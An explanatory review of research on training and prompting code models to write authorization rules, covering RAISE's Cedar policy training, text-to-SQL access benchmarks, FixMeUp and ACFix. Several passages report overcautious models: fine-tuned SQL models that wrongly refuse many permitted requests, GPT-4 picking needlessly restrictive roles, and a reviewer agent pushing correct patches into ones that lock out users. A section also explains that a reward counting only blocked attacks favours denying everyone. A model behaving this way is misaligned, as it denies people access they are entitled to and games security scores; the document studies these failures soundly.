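# Can fine-tuned code models write reliable authorization logic, and how are their errors caught?

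## What authorization logic is and what it means to get it right

Authorization logic is the part of a program that decides who may do what to which data. For example, it lets a patient open her own test results but not her neighbour's, and it lets a clerk enter an invoice but not pay it. Language models now write a large share of new code, including access rules, and some researchers train models specifically to write such rules. We need to define what counts as correct authorization logic before we can judge whether these models write it reliably and which checks catch their mistakes before the software goes live.

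### A login is not a permission

Authorization means verifying that a particular person or program has approval for the action it requests. This definition comes from the US standards agency NIST and is used in the *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit software security foundation. Authentication means verifying who that person or program is. An ordinary user who types the right password has been authenticated, but the site must still keep her from using the administrator's functions.

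Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, give a small example. A web application has a route (an address that the server answers) for fetching an invoice by its number. The route first checks that the caller has logged in. It then looks up the invoice with the requested number and returns it. Nothing compares the invoice's owner with the caller, so anyone with an account can ask for invoice 1041, then 1042, and read other customers' bills. One added line repairs it:

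```python
@login_required                                  # authentication
def get_invoice(invoice_id):
    return Invoice.query.filter(
        Invoice.id == invoice_id,
        Invoice.account_id == current_user.id,   # the fix: authorization
    ).first()
```

With that line in place, a request for somebody else's invoice finds nothing.

Whether the code is wrong without it depends on the application. Duarte and colleagues point out that the same handler would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents. In SQL injection, by contrast, an attacker slips database commands into something like a search box. Text from a stranger should never be able to alter a database command in any application, so a tool can trace such flows with rules written once for the whole programming language. Authorization is a relation, permitted(*u*, *r*), between a user *u* and a resource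 *r*, and every application has its own.

The presence of a check in the code is therefore weak evidence that the authorization is correct, because the check may test the wrong user, resource, role or scope. The login check on the invoice route, for example, correctly verifies that the user is logged in, but not that the user is allowed to access the invoice.

### Kinds of rule, kinds of flaw, and where the check sits

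Under role-based access control, a person's job title determines what they may do. Attribute-based access control also considers other facts about the request. Inetimi (2024), writing for the authorization vendor Cerbos, lists the time, the user's location and the device as typical ones. Ownership rules base access on the relationship between a particular user and a particular record, as on the invoice page. Real systems combine these approaches. *A Taxonomy of Functional Security Features and How They Can Be Located* (Hermann, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses the running example of a hospital records system in which any doctor or nurse may store data about a patient, but only the doctor the patient has chosen may retrieve it. A role check alone would let every doctor in the hospital retrieve every patient's data.

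Security practitioners call the resulting flaws broken access control and classify them by how specific the missing rule is. In a function-level flaw, a whole operation, such as deleting a user account, lacks the role check it needs. In an object-level flaw, abbreviated BOLA or IDOR, the user is allowed to perform the operation but not on a particular record, which she reaches by changing an identifier. The invoice page has this flaw. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) adds property-level flaws, where a user who is allowed to see a record also receives fields she isn't allowed to see, such as salaries sent along with phone numbers in a staff directory.

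The rule is also distinct from the code that enforces it. A decision point applies the rule to a request and returns allow or deny, and an enforcement point carries out that decision. Frontegg, another vendor, notes that a small application can keep both in one process, while a larger one may evaluate its rules in one engine and enforce the decisions in many services. On the invoice page, a single database query does both jobs. When the two are separate, either can fail on its own. A route might never consult a correct rule, or it might consult a bad rule and enforce the wrong decision. Hiding a button in the browser is not enforcement, since anyone can send the request without the button.

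### Two ways to be wrong

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of real access-control flaws for models to repair, and their exact definition of a correct repair also works for authorization in general. Let *Q* be the set of all requests an application could receive. The intended policy is a function *P* that maps each request in *Q* to allow or deny, according to what the application's owners want, even if nobody has written the policy down. The code has its own function, *P*<sub>impl</sub>, which maps each request to what the program actually does with it. Anyone can observe *P*<sub>impl</sub> by sending requests, but doing so doesn't reveal *P*.

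The two functions can differ on two sets of requests:

- **Under-restriction:** all *q* in *Q* with *P*(*q*) = deny and *P*<sub>impl</sub>(*q*) = allow. If this set has any member, the application has a vulnerability.
- **Over-restriction:** all *q* in *Q* with *P*(*q*) = allow and *P*<sub>impl</sub>(*q*) = deny. These are functional faults: the customer who cannot open her own invoice.

The logic is right when its under-restriction and over-restriction sets are both empty. The over-restriction set is easy to forget. A program that refuses every request has an empty under-restriction set and passes any test suite made only of attacks, but its over-restriction set contains every request the owners wanted it to allow. A program that allows every request has the opposite fault and passes every test of legitimate use. A model can therefore do well on a security score that counts only blocked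 attacks by writing code that refuses more requests.

Liu and colleagues require that a patch deny every request that exploits the reported flaw and that it not newly deny any legitimate request. Their printed formula for the second condition omits "legitimate", so read literally it would forbid fixing any flaw, but the paper's text states the condition correctly. The first condition covers only the reported flaw, so a patch can count as effective while the application still has other flaws.

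### A payment rule with eight cases

The invoice page lacked one condition, but in many authorization errors all the conditions are present and combined wrongly. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, work through a rule where this can happen: finance managers may pay invoices only during business hours, and the invoices must be approved unless the manager is on the corporate network.

The correct rule gives a finance manager access only during business hours, and only from the corporate network or with an approved invoice. These three yes-or-no conditions make eight combinations, and the rule refuses everyone else in all eight.

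| Business hours | Corporate network | Invoice approved | Correct rule | Exception as a separate permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | allow | allow |
| yes | yes | no | allow | allow |
| yes | no | yes | allow | allow |
| yes | no | no | deny | deny |
| no | yes | yes | deny | **allow** |
| no | yes | no | deny | **allow** |
| no | no | yes | deny | deny |
| no | no | no | deny | deny |

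The last column comes from a version that looks natural in Cedar, a language for authorization policies. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. Suppose one permit covers approved invoices in business hours, and a second covers requests from the corporate network. Each seems to match half of the sentence, but the second allows network requests at any hour because the first permit's conditions don't apply to it. Together, the two permits allow five combinations, while the correct rule allows three.

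The two extra ones are both payments made outside business hours from the corporate network, one for an approved invoice and one for an unapproved invoice. The second is more alarming because it lets someone using a manager's account on an office computer pay an unapproved invoice at two in the morning. The policy's author can fix this by combining all the conditions into a single permit, or by keeping both permits and adding a rule that forbids every payment outside business hours.

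A policy can also be too strict for the same requirement. If a cautious author drops the exception and demands approval everywhere, the policy allows only two combinations, and a manager in the office at noon cannot make a payment that the company wants to allow. An empty policy allows no combinations, so it wrongly denies the three that should be allowed.

All of this assumes that everyone reads the requirement the same way, but the short English sentence is ambiguous. "Unless they are on the corporate network" might lift only the approval requirement, or it might lift both restrictions. On the second reading, the five-combination policy is correct. Zhou and colleagues rule out that reading with a longer requirement that lists each allowed and denied case. Without that list, a reviewer could not tell from reading the code whether it is wrong.

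Eight cases fit in a table, but twenty independent yes-or-no conditions would give more than a million cases. This is why Cedar's designers made the language simple enough for a solver to prove how policies compare.

### What the models do, and the two forms of the task

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. A code language model is trained on large amounts of source code and can write programs from a description. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

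Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples or tasks. It is meant to make the model better at the narrow job while keeping its general ability, but neither result is guaranteed.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on examples with correct answers, making it more likely to reproduce those answers token by token. Zhou and colleagues used 4,386 such examples. In each, the input was a written requirement and a schema (a declaration of the users, resources, actions and data fields that exist), and the answer was a Cedar policy that had already passed formal checks.

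LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. It freezes a large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. Zhou and colleagues used thin matrices of width 64 in their supervised stage. At that width, adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This let them adapt models of 9 and 27 billion parameters on four graphics processors.

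Reinforcement learning doesn't require example answers. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Zhou and colleagues gave an authorization policy a score of 1 if it passed every check and 0 otherwise. The results therefore depend on what the program checks. If it checked only for security holes, training would lead the model to write policies that deny everyone access.

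These methods can serve two rather different jobs, and results on one do not carry over to the other without evidence.

The first job is to insert authorization checks into application code. The model has to find where a check belongs, work out what it should be, and write it in the application's own idiom. Liu and colleagues describe how this idiom varies across applications, which may keep their checks in session variables, database permission tables or their own validation routines, often spread over many files. The intended policy is seldom written down, and the source code is often its only real specification, which is a problem when that code may be wrong.

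The second job is to write rules in a policy language such as Cedar. Given a requirement and a schema, the model returns a short set of rules. This job is much easier to measure because someone has already stated the policy, at least in English, and a solver can check the output. But it doesn't include the application code, which must still consult the policy on every relevant route and supply it with correct facts. In the payments example, the policy receives "business hours" as a true or false value. If the application computes that value in the wrong time zone, even a correct policy can allow payments at midnight. Writing good Cedar also doesn't show that a model would have noticed the missing line on the invoice page.

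### How serious the errors are

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks broken access control first, as the previous edition did. It lists authentication failures separately, in seventh place. On average, 3.73% of the applications tested had one or more of the 40 weakness types in the access-control category. Cryptographic failures were slightly more common, at 3.80%, but rank fourth, so the order does not follow frequency alone. OWASP warns that its data largely reflect what the industry can test automatically. Since authorization flaws are hard to detect automatically, the true share of affected applications is probably higher.

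MITRE, which maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, includes four that directly concern authorization in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). Missing Authorization rose from ninth to fourth in a year, and Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key, the weakness behind the invoice page, rose from 30th to 24th. Incorrect Authorization is 17th and Improper Access Control is 19th. The ranking draws on 39,080 public vulnerability records, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025).

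Evidence about actual attacks is more mixed. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA counts broken access control among a handful of avoidable errors behind a disproportionate share of real-world exploitation. Yet of the vulnerabilities counted in the Top 25, five from the four authorization entries combined appear in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, compared with 20 from operating-system command injection alone. One likely reason is that public catalogues track products that many organisations install, while a missing ownership check is often in one company's own web application and never gets a public identifier.

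A single such flaw can still do lasting damage. Duarte and colleagues recount that in November 2025, broken access control in the peer-review platform OpenReview exposed the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for more than 10,000 submissions to a machine-learning conference. People who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers restored the earlier scores and reassigned the area chair of every submission, but could not make anyone anonymous again.

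Researchers disagree about how to get a model to write authorization logic reliably. Some would train a specialised model on authorization tasks until it produces correct rules at the first attempt. Others think a strong general model mostly lacks context, so they give it the whole repository and feedback on its failures. A third group would trust no model's output, specialised or general, until a solver has proved it against a formal statement of what the policy must allow and deny. These approaches overlap in practice. For example, Zhou and colleagues train a small specialised model and use a solver to grade its output.

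## The case for training a specialised model

The strongest evidence for specialised training comes from RAISE (Zhou et al., September 2026). The study trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model, to turn a written requirement into a Cedar policy. Before training, the model got 10 of 375 test requirements right. Afterwards it got 176, with one attempt at each and no solver to help it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 126 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got 115. If the result generalises, an organisation that wants reliable access rules needs a few thousand good examples and an automatic grader more than it needs the most capable general model.

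### The data and the grader

Zhou and colleagues first had to build a dataset, because they knew of none that paired written requirements with policies a solver could check. Their dataset, CedarInstruct, has 5,800 scenarios from 44 domains, such as invoice approval, and another 1,408 about one invented organisation.

For each of the 44 domains, the researchers wrote a template by hand that lists the roles, the records and their fields, and the possible actions. A program then drew combinations of rules that the template could support. These could include separation of duty (whoever created an invoice may not approve it) and a lifecycle gate (only an approved invoice can go out for payment). GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, described each combination in plain English. The system from Vatsa, Shome and colleagues' *AutoCedar* (2026) then produced the schema, a target policy and the checks. The researchers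 discarded any scenario whose target policy failed its own checks.

Most of the scenarios are small, with 4,974 of the 5,800 governing a single action. None depends on earlier requests or a total across many records, so the data excludes rules such as a daily spending limit. The researchers used 4,386 scenarios for supervised fine-tuning and 1,039 for reinforcement learning, and kept 375 for the final test.

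The grader is a verification plan, a list of checks that a solver runs on a candidate policy. Write sem(*P*) for the set of requests that policy *P* allows. Each check has a small reference policy *R* and a domain *D*, which limits the check to one kind of user, action and resource. There are three types:

- **Ceiling:** sem(*P*) ∩ *D* ⊆ sem(*R*). Within the domain, the policy allows nothing that the reference denies.
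- **Floor:** sem(*R*) ∩ *D* ⊆ sem(*P*). Within the domain, the policy allows everything that the reference allows.
- **Liveness:** sem(*P*) ∩ sem(*R*) ∩ *D* ≠ ∅. The policy allows at least one of the requests that the reference allows, so the workflow remains possible.

A failed ceiling means the policy allows at least one request that the plan forbids (an under-restriction), and a failed floor means it denies at least one that the plan allows (an over-restriction). In either case, the solver can usually also return a counterexample, a concrete request that the policy decides wrongly.

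The plan for the payment rule from the previous section has five checks. The table applies them to the correct rule and to three wrong versions: the one that grants the network exception as a separate permit, the one that requires approval everywhere, and the empty policy.

| Check | Correct rule | Separate permit | Approval everywhere | Empty policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor: in business hours and off the network, allow payment of approved invoices | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |
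| Floor: in business hours and on the network, allow payment of any invoice | pass | pass | **fail** | **fail** |
| Ceiling: allow only finance managers, and only on the network or with approval | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Ceiling: allow nothing outside business hours | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
| Liveness: allow at least one legitimate payment | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |

The two floors together cover exactly the three combinations that the company wants to allow, and the two ceilings together permit only those three. Any policy that passes all four therefore allows the same requests as the correct rule, however its author wrote it. (In this plan the liveness check adds nothing, because a policy that passes either floor must pass it too.)

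A policy counts as correct only if it is valid Cedar, fits the schema and passes every check. This standard is demanding, since the plans average 7.65 checks each, but it is the right one for security. The policy with the separate permit passes four of its five checks and still lets someone pay invoices at 2 a.m.

### Learning the language from examples

The first stage of training was supervised fine-tuning on the 4,386 target policies, with three passes through the data. Training minimised the average of −log *p* over the tokens of the target policy, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. The examples contained only finished rules, with no reasoning.

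Most of the improvement came from this stage. Qwen3.5-9B went from 2.67% correct to 42.93%, and the larger Qwen3.8-27B went from 28.80% to 46.40%.

Some of that gain comes from better Cedar syntax. Before training, almost none of the policies either model wrote from a plain prompt were valid. With a Cedar cheat sheet in the prompt, 45% of the small model's policies and 80% of the larger model's were valid. After training, more than 99% were valid for both models.

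Before training, 5.9% of the small model's valid policies were also correct, compared with 36.1% of the larger model's. The larger model was already slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra (34.3%) and Claude Opus 5 (30.7%) on this measure. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it could already reason about authorization and mainly lacked the language to express it. The small model probably had to learn some of the reasoning as well, since its figure rose to 43.3% after training. This comparison is slightly imprecise, because an untrained model may write valid Cedar mostly for the easier requirements.

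More of the same training did not help. A fourth pass through the data left the small model's score unchanged, and an extra pass on the 1,039 scenarios reserved for reinforcement learning lowered it by 5.60 points. The researchers did not try training on all 5,425 scenarios from the start, so it is unclear how much a larger set of examples would help.

### When all eight attempts fail

The second stage was reinforcement learning. The standard method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with each other. Here the model writes eight policies for one requirement, and GRPO converts the pass-or-fail reward *r*<sub>k</sub> of policy *k*, which is 1 or 0, into an advantage:

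*A*<sub>k</sub> = (*r*<sub>k</sub> − *r̄*) / (*s* + *δ*)

Here *r̄* is the mean of the eight rewards, *s* is their standard deviation, and *δ* (0.0001) prevents division by zero. Training makes the tokens of a policy more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If one of the eight policies passes, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.354. The successful policy then gets an advantage of about 2.47 and each failure gets about −0.35, which moves the model towards the successful policy.

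Now suppose all eight fail. Every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0, and every advantage is (0 − 0) / (0 + 0.0001) = 0. The model learns nothing from this requirement, however long training continues. Eight successes also give advantages of 0, but that does no harm because the model already meets the requirement. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure case the learning cliff.

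The cliff was a large problem in RAISE. During training with the pass-or-fail reward, 38.57% of the small model's groups and 33.06% of the larger model's contained no correct policy. The models had the most to learn from the requirements behind these groups. After pass-or-fail training, the small model got two more test scenarios right and the larger model got six fewer.

As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues tried partial credit, a reward that grows with the share of checks passed. It lowered the small model's score by 0.80 points and raised the larger model's by 0.53. Most policies that fall short receive 0.15 + 0.65 × (share passed). In the payment example, the version with the separate permit lets people pay invoices at night, while the version that demands approval everywhere is only slightly too cautious. Both pass four checks of five, so both would receive 0.67, a large reward for a wrong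 policy.

None of three other methods gained more than 0.80 points on either model. The first ranked one failed policy above another if it passed all the same checks and at least one more. The second and third used written descriptions of the failed checks. In the second, the model used them to revise its failed policies, and in the third, a copy of the model that could see them acted as the teacher.

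### Turning failures into hints

The method that did help, RAISE-OC, also uses the solver's diagnosis, but it has the model start afresh with a hint. When all eight policies for a requirement fail, it proceeds as follows:

1. It pools the failed checks and counts how many of the eight policies failed each one.
2. It takes up to four of the most common failures and makes each into a separate hint. A hint consists of the check's description in English and, if the solver found one, a counterexample.
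3. The model writes eight new policies, divided as evenly as possible among the hints. With four hints, each gets two attempts.
4. The solver grades every new policy against the whole plan, and the method computes advantages only among policies that share a hint.

For the payment rule, a hint might state that finance managers may not issue payments outside business hours and include the case of a finance manager on the corporate network making a request after hours. The prompt contains neither the failed policy nor the target policy. The solver grades against the full plan, so a model that fixes the business-hours error by breaking something else gets no credit.

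With two attempts per hint, the model learns only if exactly one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of this is 2*p*(1 − *p*), at most one half. Even so, the hints lowered the share of groups with no success from 35.28% to 22.64% for the small model and from 31.64% to 17.87% for the larger one. Some of that drop comes from the second round of eight attempts, because more attempts alone would produce some successes.

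### Correcting for the missing hint

Nobody will supply these hints once the model is in use. Training on hinted answers as if they were ordinary ones could make the model good at following hints it will never see again. Agrawal and colleagues address this by weighting each token of a hinted answer by the ratio

*ρ* = (probability of the token without the hint) / (probability of the token with the hint)

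A token's weight is its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the version that wrote the answer. Suppose the model writes a business-hours condition where one belongs with probability 0.9 when it has the hint and 0.3 when it doesn't. The weight is then 0.3/0.9, or one third. A token that is about as likely without the hint as with it has a weight near 1.

Agrawal and colleagues also calculate the average weight. Let *p* be the model's chance of success without the hint and *q* its chance with the hint. The average weight of a hinted success is the sum, over all successful answers, of each answer's weight times its probability with the hint, divided by *q*. The probabilities with the hint cancel, so the sum is *p* and the average is *p*/*q*. By the same argument, the average weight of a failure is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*).

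If a model succeeds 2% of the time alone and 50% of the time with a hint, its successes with the hint keep only 4% of their credit on average, while its failures count almost double. The method discounts the successes it creates, but not equally. An answer copied from the hint loses nearly all its credit, while an answer the model might well have found alone keeps most of it. The discount is therefore smaller when the hint reveals little, as with a solver's short diagnosis.

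This analysis applies to whole answers, but both studies apply the weights token by token and limit how far they can move the model. The exact guarantee therefore does not carry over, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, and the support for the correction is mainly experimental. In RAISE, hints without the correction improved on supervised fine-tuning by 1.34 points for the small model and 0.80 for the larger one. With the correction, the gains were 4.00 and 1.60 points. Agrawal and colleagues found that the correction also helped in mathematics, where they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 595 problems that it had failed 64 times each. The model averaged 31.7% on three benchmarks with the correction, compared with 30.3% for the best method that used hints without it and 27.8% for plain GRPO. At 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, some of the uncorrected methods did worse than using no hints.

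### The results

| Model | Valid Cedar (%) | Correct (%) | Correct among valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.87 | 33.60 | 34.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.00 | 30.67 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 45.07 | 2.67 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, supervised | 99.20 | 42.93 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, RAISE-OC | 99.20 | 46.93 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 79.73 | 28.80 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, supervised | 99.73 | 46.40 | 46.5 |
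| Qwen3.8-27B, RAISE-OC | 99.73 | 48.00 | 48.1 |

The two general models wrote nearly perfect Cedar syntax, so unfamiliarity with it does not explain their low scores. The trained models were also quicker and much cheaper. The small one took 3.85 seconds and cost about a hundredth of a cent per policy, while GPT-6 Astra took 14.3 seconds and cost about six cents. Part of that gap arises because the researchers ran the general models through coding tools that resend a large context with every call.

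Even the best trained model still gets more than half of its policies wrong. The errors also tend to be the more dangerous kind, allowing too much access rather than too little. The small RAISE-OC model failed 25.3% of the checks for allowing too much and 16.0% of the checks for denying too much. GPT-6 Astra did worse on both, at 35.7% and 20.3%. Claude Opus 5 failed 39.6% of the first kind but only 12.4% of the second, so its errors are more skewed towards allowing too much. Policies from any of these models need a further check before an organisation deploys them.

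When Zhou and colleagues showed the small supervised model its failed checks and the solver's counterexamples and asked for a repair, its score rose from 42.93% to 64.00%. Telling the model only that it had failed raised the score to 45.33%. After two repairs, RAISE-OC reached 70.40% on the small model and 78.93% on the larger one, but plain pass-or-fail training ended higher on the larger model, at 80.80%. A team that can run the solver at deployment may therefore gain little from the elaborate second stage of training.

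### New schemas and a single organisation

The 375 test scenarios are new combinations of rules, but they come from the same 44 templates as the training data and use the same roles, records and actions. To test whether the skill extends beyond those templates, the researchers used CedarBench, a separately built set of 221 tasks, after converting its inputs to the same style of written requirement.

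Much of the skill carried over to unfamiliar schemas. The small model rose from 0% correct to 39.37% after supervised fine-tuning and 43.44% after RAISE-OC. The larger model rose from 1.36% to 49.77% and then 52.49%. But only about two thirds of the trained models' policies were valid Cedar, down from more than 99% on the familiar templates. Of the small model's valid policies, about 65% were correct, a better rate than on the original test. The tasks seem to have been easier, but the models made mistakes in syntax that they had apparently mastered. The small model solved two more tasks with RAISE-OC than with pass-or-fail training.

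The test on the invented organisation is closer to how a company might use such a model, because a company usually keeps its schema fixed while its rules change. All 1,408 scenarios share one document-approval schema with six actions: read, edit, share, approve, delete and manage access. The researchers trained the small model for one more pass on 1,024 of them and tested it on 256 new combinations of rules. Its score rose from 7.81% to 94.92%, or 243 of 256. A second version, which was given the verification plan along with each requirement, solved 248. This stage used a different method from RAISE-OC, in which a teacher copy of the model had access to the correct policy.

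These two scores are the highest in the study and the most encouraging for this approach, but they come from a small setting where the same rules and checks recur. They also required about a thousand verified examples from the organisation itself. Few organisations have written down that many access requirements, let alone checked them.

The model's starting score on the organisation's cases was only 7.81%, although it had scored 42.93% on the main test. When the researchers put the verification plan into the prompt, with no further training, its score on the organisation's cases rose to 58.20%. The plan helps by breaking the requirement into simple statements. But it also settles what the requirement means, and the model may have scored poorly partly because it lacked that information.

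### How much of the lead is skill

This raises a doubt about the comparison with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. A written requirement often has more than one reasonable reading, and the plan encodes only one. The pipeline that produced the 4,386 training examples also produced the test plans, so a trained model can learn which reading the pipeline tends to produce. In this study, the general models had only a short prompt, with no worked examples to show which reading was expected.

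GPT-5.5's score supports the suspicion. Zhou and colleagues left it out of the main comparison because it had written the requirements and helped to build the plans. It got 38.13% correct, more than either of the other general models, even though only 82.93% of its policies were valid. So about 46% of its valid policies were correct, nearly the same rate as the trained models achieved. GPT-5.5 had no special training in Cedar policies for this test. What sets it apart from the other two is that its own readings went into the grading. (Its valid policies may also have been for the easier requirements, so this falls short of proof.)

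Vatsa and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the schemas and descriptions of 100 CedarBench tasks, and it solved 85 in a single attempt with no feedback. The trained Qwen models solved about half of the full benchmark. These scores are not directly comparable because the two tests used differently worded inputs and different numbers of tasks. Still, the GPT-5.5 result is further reason to doubt that general models are uniformly bad at Cedar, and RAISE did not test any general models on CedarBench.

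The specialised model's lead would still have some value if it came entirely from learned conventions, because an organisation wants a model that interprets requirements the way it does. But the model would then need retraining for each organisation's conventions, and a general model might learn them too from a few dozen worked examples in its prompt. The most useful next test would compare the specialised model with a general model prompted this way.

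The plans can also be wrong. The researchers had a model review a sample of them for faithfulness to the requirements and checked part of that sample by hand. Vatsa and colleagues tested the plan-building method on 200 cases with independently produced correct policies. Of the 197 policies that passed their plans, 19 differed from the correct policy, in each case because the plan was wrong. In 16 of them, the plan required access that the correct policy denied. If CedarInstruct has a similar error rate, its reward sometimes trained a model to grant access that should have been denied.

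The gain from reinforcement learning is much less certain than the gain from supervised fine-tuning. Each score comes from a single training run, and RAISE-OC's improvement over supervised fine-tuning amounts to 15 of 375 scenarios for the small model and 6 for the larger one. Results with different hint limits suggest that chance could produce differences of that size. The small model scored 44.53% with at most one hint per requirement, 41.87% with at most two, which is below the supervised model, and 46.93% with four. There is no obvious reason for two hints to be worse than both one and four, so some of this variation is probably noise. Supervised fine-tuning raised the small model's score from 2.67% to 42.93%, a gain far too large to be explained by noise.

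### When the policy is already in the prompt

Other researchers have fine-tuned models for a related task in which the policy needs no interpretation. The prompt contains a user's question in English and states which tables and columns the user's role may read. The model should write a database query that answers the question if the role permits it, and refuse otherwise.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury et al., 2025) compares three designs. In the first, one model received the policy and did everything. In the second, one model wrote the query and another, GPT-4o-mini, checked it against the policy. In the third, the researchers fine-tuned the model from the first design with LoRA. They trained it only on Spider, a benchmark of questions about many databases, and tested it on both Spider and BIRD, which has larger databases and longer policies. The scores below are F1 for refusals,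 which is high only if the model refuses most forbidden requests and few permitted ones.

| Model and test | Prompt only | Separate checker | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B on Spider | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA 3.1 on Spider | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B on BIRD | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA 3.1 on BIRD | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

Fine-tuning came out ahead on the kind of data used for training and clearly behind on the other kind. The separate checker held up much better, although that depended on which model did the checking. When Mistral-7B checked its own queries, the Spider score fell to 0.66.

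Both approaches wrongly permitted more requests when policies were long. The fine-tuned Mistral wrongly permitted 8% of requests under short policies and 40% under long ones, which averaged about 22,700 characters. For a pipeline with GPT-4o-mini in both roles, the rate rose from 5.5% to 33%. Fine-tuning did make the models much better at writing queries. On Spider, Mistral's permitted queries returned the right answer 76% of the time, up from 9% with a prompt alone. As with Cedar, a good part of the benefit came from learning to write the output language better.

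Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, fine-tuned a model that already specialised in writing queries, so it had less fluency to gain. On Spider, the share of requests for which it wrote a forbidden query fell from about 50% to 6%. But the model, which had not refused any allowed requests before, now wrongly refused 20% of all requests. Only about half of the requests were allowed, so this was roughly two in five of them. The share of allowed requests that it answered correctly fell from about 61% to 45% on Spider, and from 38% to 17% on BIRD.

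GPT-5, with no fine-tuning and the same policy in its prompt, violated the policy on 2.6% of Spider requests and wrongly refused 2.0%. The general model did better here, the reverse of the result in RAISE. One likely reason is that the prompt spells out the permissions, so there is no in-house way of interpreting them for a model to learn through fine-tuning.

Fei and colleagues conclude that their fine-tuned models had become biased towards refusal and had not learned to reason about permissions in general. This bias was easy to learn because the right answer to every forbidden request in their training data was the same standard refusal. In CedarInstruct, each requirement has its own target policy, so a model cannot rely on one standard answer, and a model whose policies deny too much fails the floor checks.

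## The case for repository context and feedback

The main alternative to fine-tuning is to give a model the application's code and feedback on its errors, without changing its weights. Supporters of this approach think a strong general model can already reason about ownership, roles and exceptions, and goes wrong mostly because it lacks information about how the application names its permission fields, which helper functions exist, and which other pages reach the same data. If they are right, providing that context and feedback should help more than retraining.

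The idea that an application's own code holds much of the answer is older than language models.

### Copying a check that already exists

*Fix Me Up* (Son, McKinley and Shmatikov, 2013) presents a tool that repairs missing authorization checks in PHP web applications. A visitor can run a PHP file directly by typing its address, so every file that does something sensitive needs a check, and developers forget some. In DNscript, an application that handles bids, the file that recorded a closed bid first checked that the visitor had a member's session. The file that deleted those records had no check, so anyone who knew its address could use it.

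The tool, FixMeUp, works in four steps:

1. A developer marks one correct check, the operations it should protect (such as writing to the database) and the user role it applies to.
2. The tool traces every statement that the check depends on and assembles them into a template. In the applications tested, the templates had between 2 and 11 statements.
3. It follows each path by which that role can reach a protected operation and looks for the same logic there.
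4. Where some of the logic is missing, it inserts only the missing statements. It then extracts the template again from the repaired code and issues a warning if the two versions differ.

FixMeUp found 38 places without the prescribed check in ten applications, the largest of which had more than 100,000 lines of code. It repaired 30 of these places correctly. Another seven already had a different check, such as a CAPTCHA, and the tool added a second one. It gave a warning for the last place.

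In DNscript, the tool copied the member check into the file that deletes bids. The check keeps out non-members but still lets any member delete any record. If members should delete only their own records, the page is still wrong, and copying the check will never reveal the error. Son and colleagues say the tool guarantees that the repaired code follows the same policy as the template, but not that the program is correct, so the developer still has to supply the policy.

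### A list of roles for smart contracts

A language model can choose between several possible rules, while FixMeUp can only copy the one it has. Zhang, Li and colleagues tried this in *ACFIX* on smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. One example is GYMNetwork, a financial application that lost about two million dollars in 2022. Anyone could call one of its deposit functions, and an attacker used it to deposit fake tokens. The developers fixed the function by attaching `onlyBank`, a rule already in the contract that admits only the application's own vault. GPT-4 on its own attached `onlyOwner`, which stops the attacker but also prevents the vault from making deposits.

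The researchers first looked at how other developers assign roles. They extracted 810,344 pairs from 344,251 contracts. Each pair consists of a role and a function that role may call. The 1,000 most common distinct pairs accounted for 82% of the total. They sorted these 1,000 pairs by hand into 48 combinations of role and permission, such as a bank that may accept deposits, and added a 49th during the evaluation.

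Their tool, ACFix, then repairs a vulnerable function as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives the names of the contract's functions, rules and variables, and picks out those that enforce roles.
2. A program analysis collects the code connected to the vulnerable function and leaves out the rest.
3. GPT-4 chooses the role and permission from the list that best fit the function, or proposes a new pair.
4. It writes a patch, reusing the contract's existing roles where it can. A set of fixed rules catches errors such as undefined names.
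5. A second GPT-4 agent reviews the patch and returns any objections, for up to three rounds.

ACFix repaired 112 of 118 real flaws, or 94.92%. GPT-4 repaired 62, or 52.54%, when it had only the vulnerable code and a description of the flaw. Removing one component at a time shows where the gain came from:

| Version | Flaws repaired (of 118) |
|---|---|
| Full ACFix | 112 |
| Without the selection of relevant code | 106 |
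| Without the reviewing agent | 103 |
| Without the list of roles | 81 |
| GPT-4 alone | 62 |

The list of roles mattered most. GPT-4 on its own tended to choose the most restrictive role, and 37 of its failed patches let only the contract's owner call the function when other users also had a right to. In three cases, the first patch was correct, but the reviewing agent's objections led to a stricter one that locked out legitimate users.

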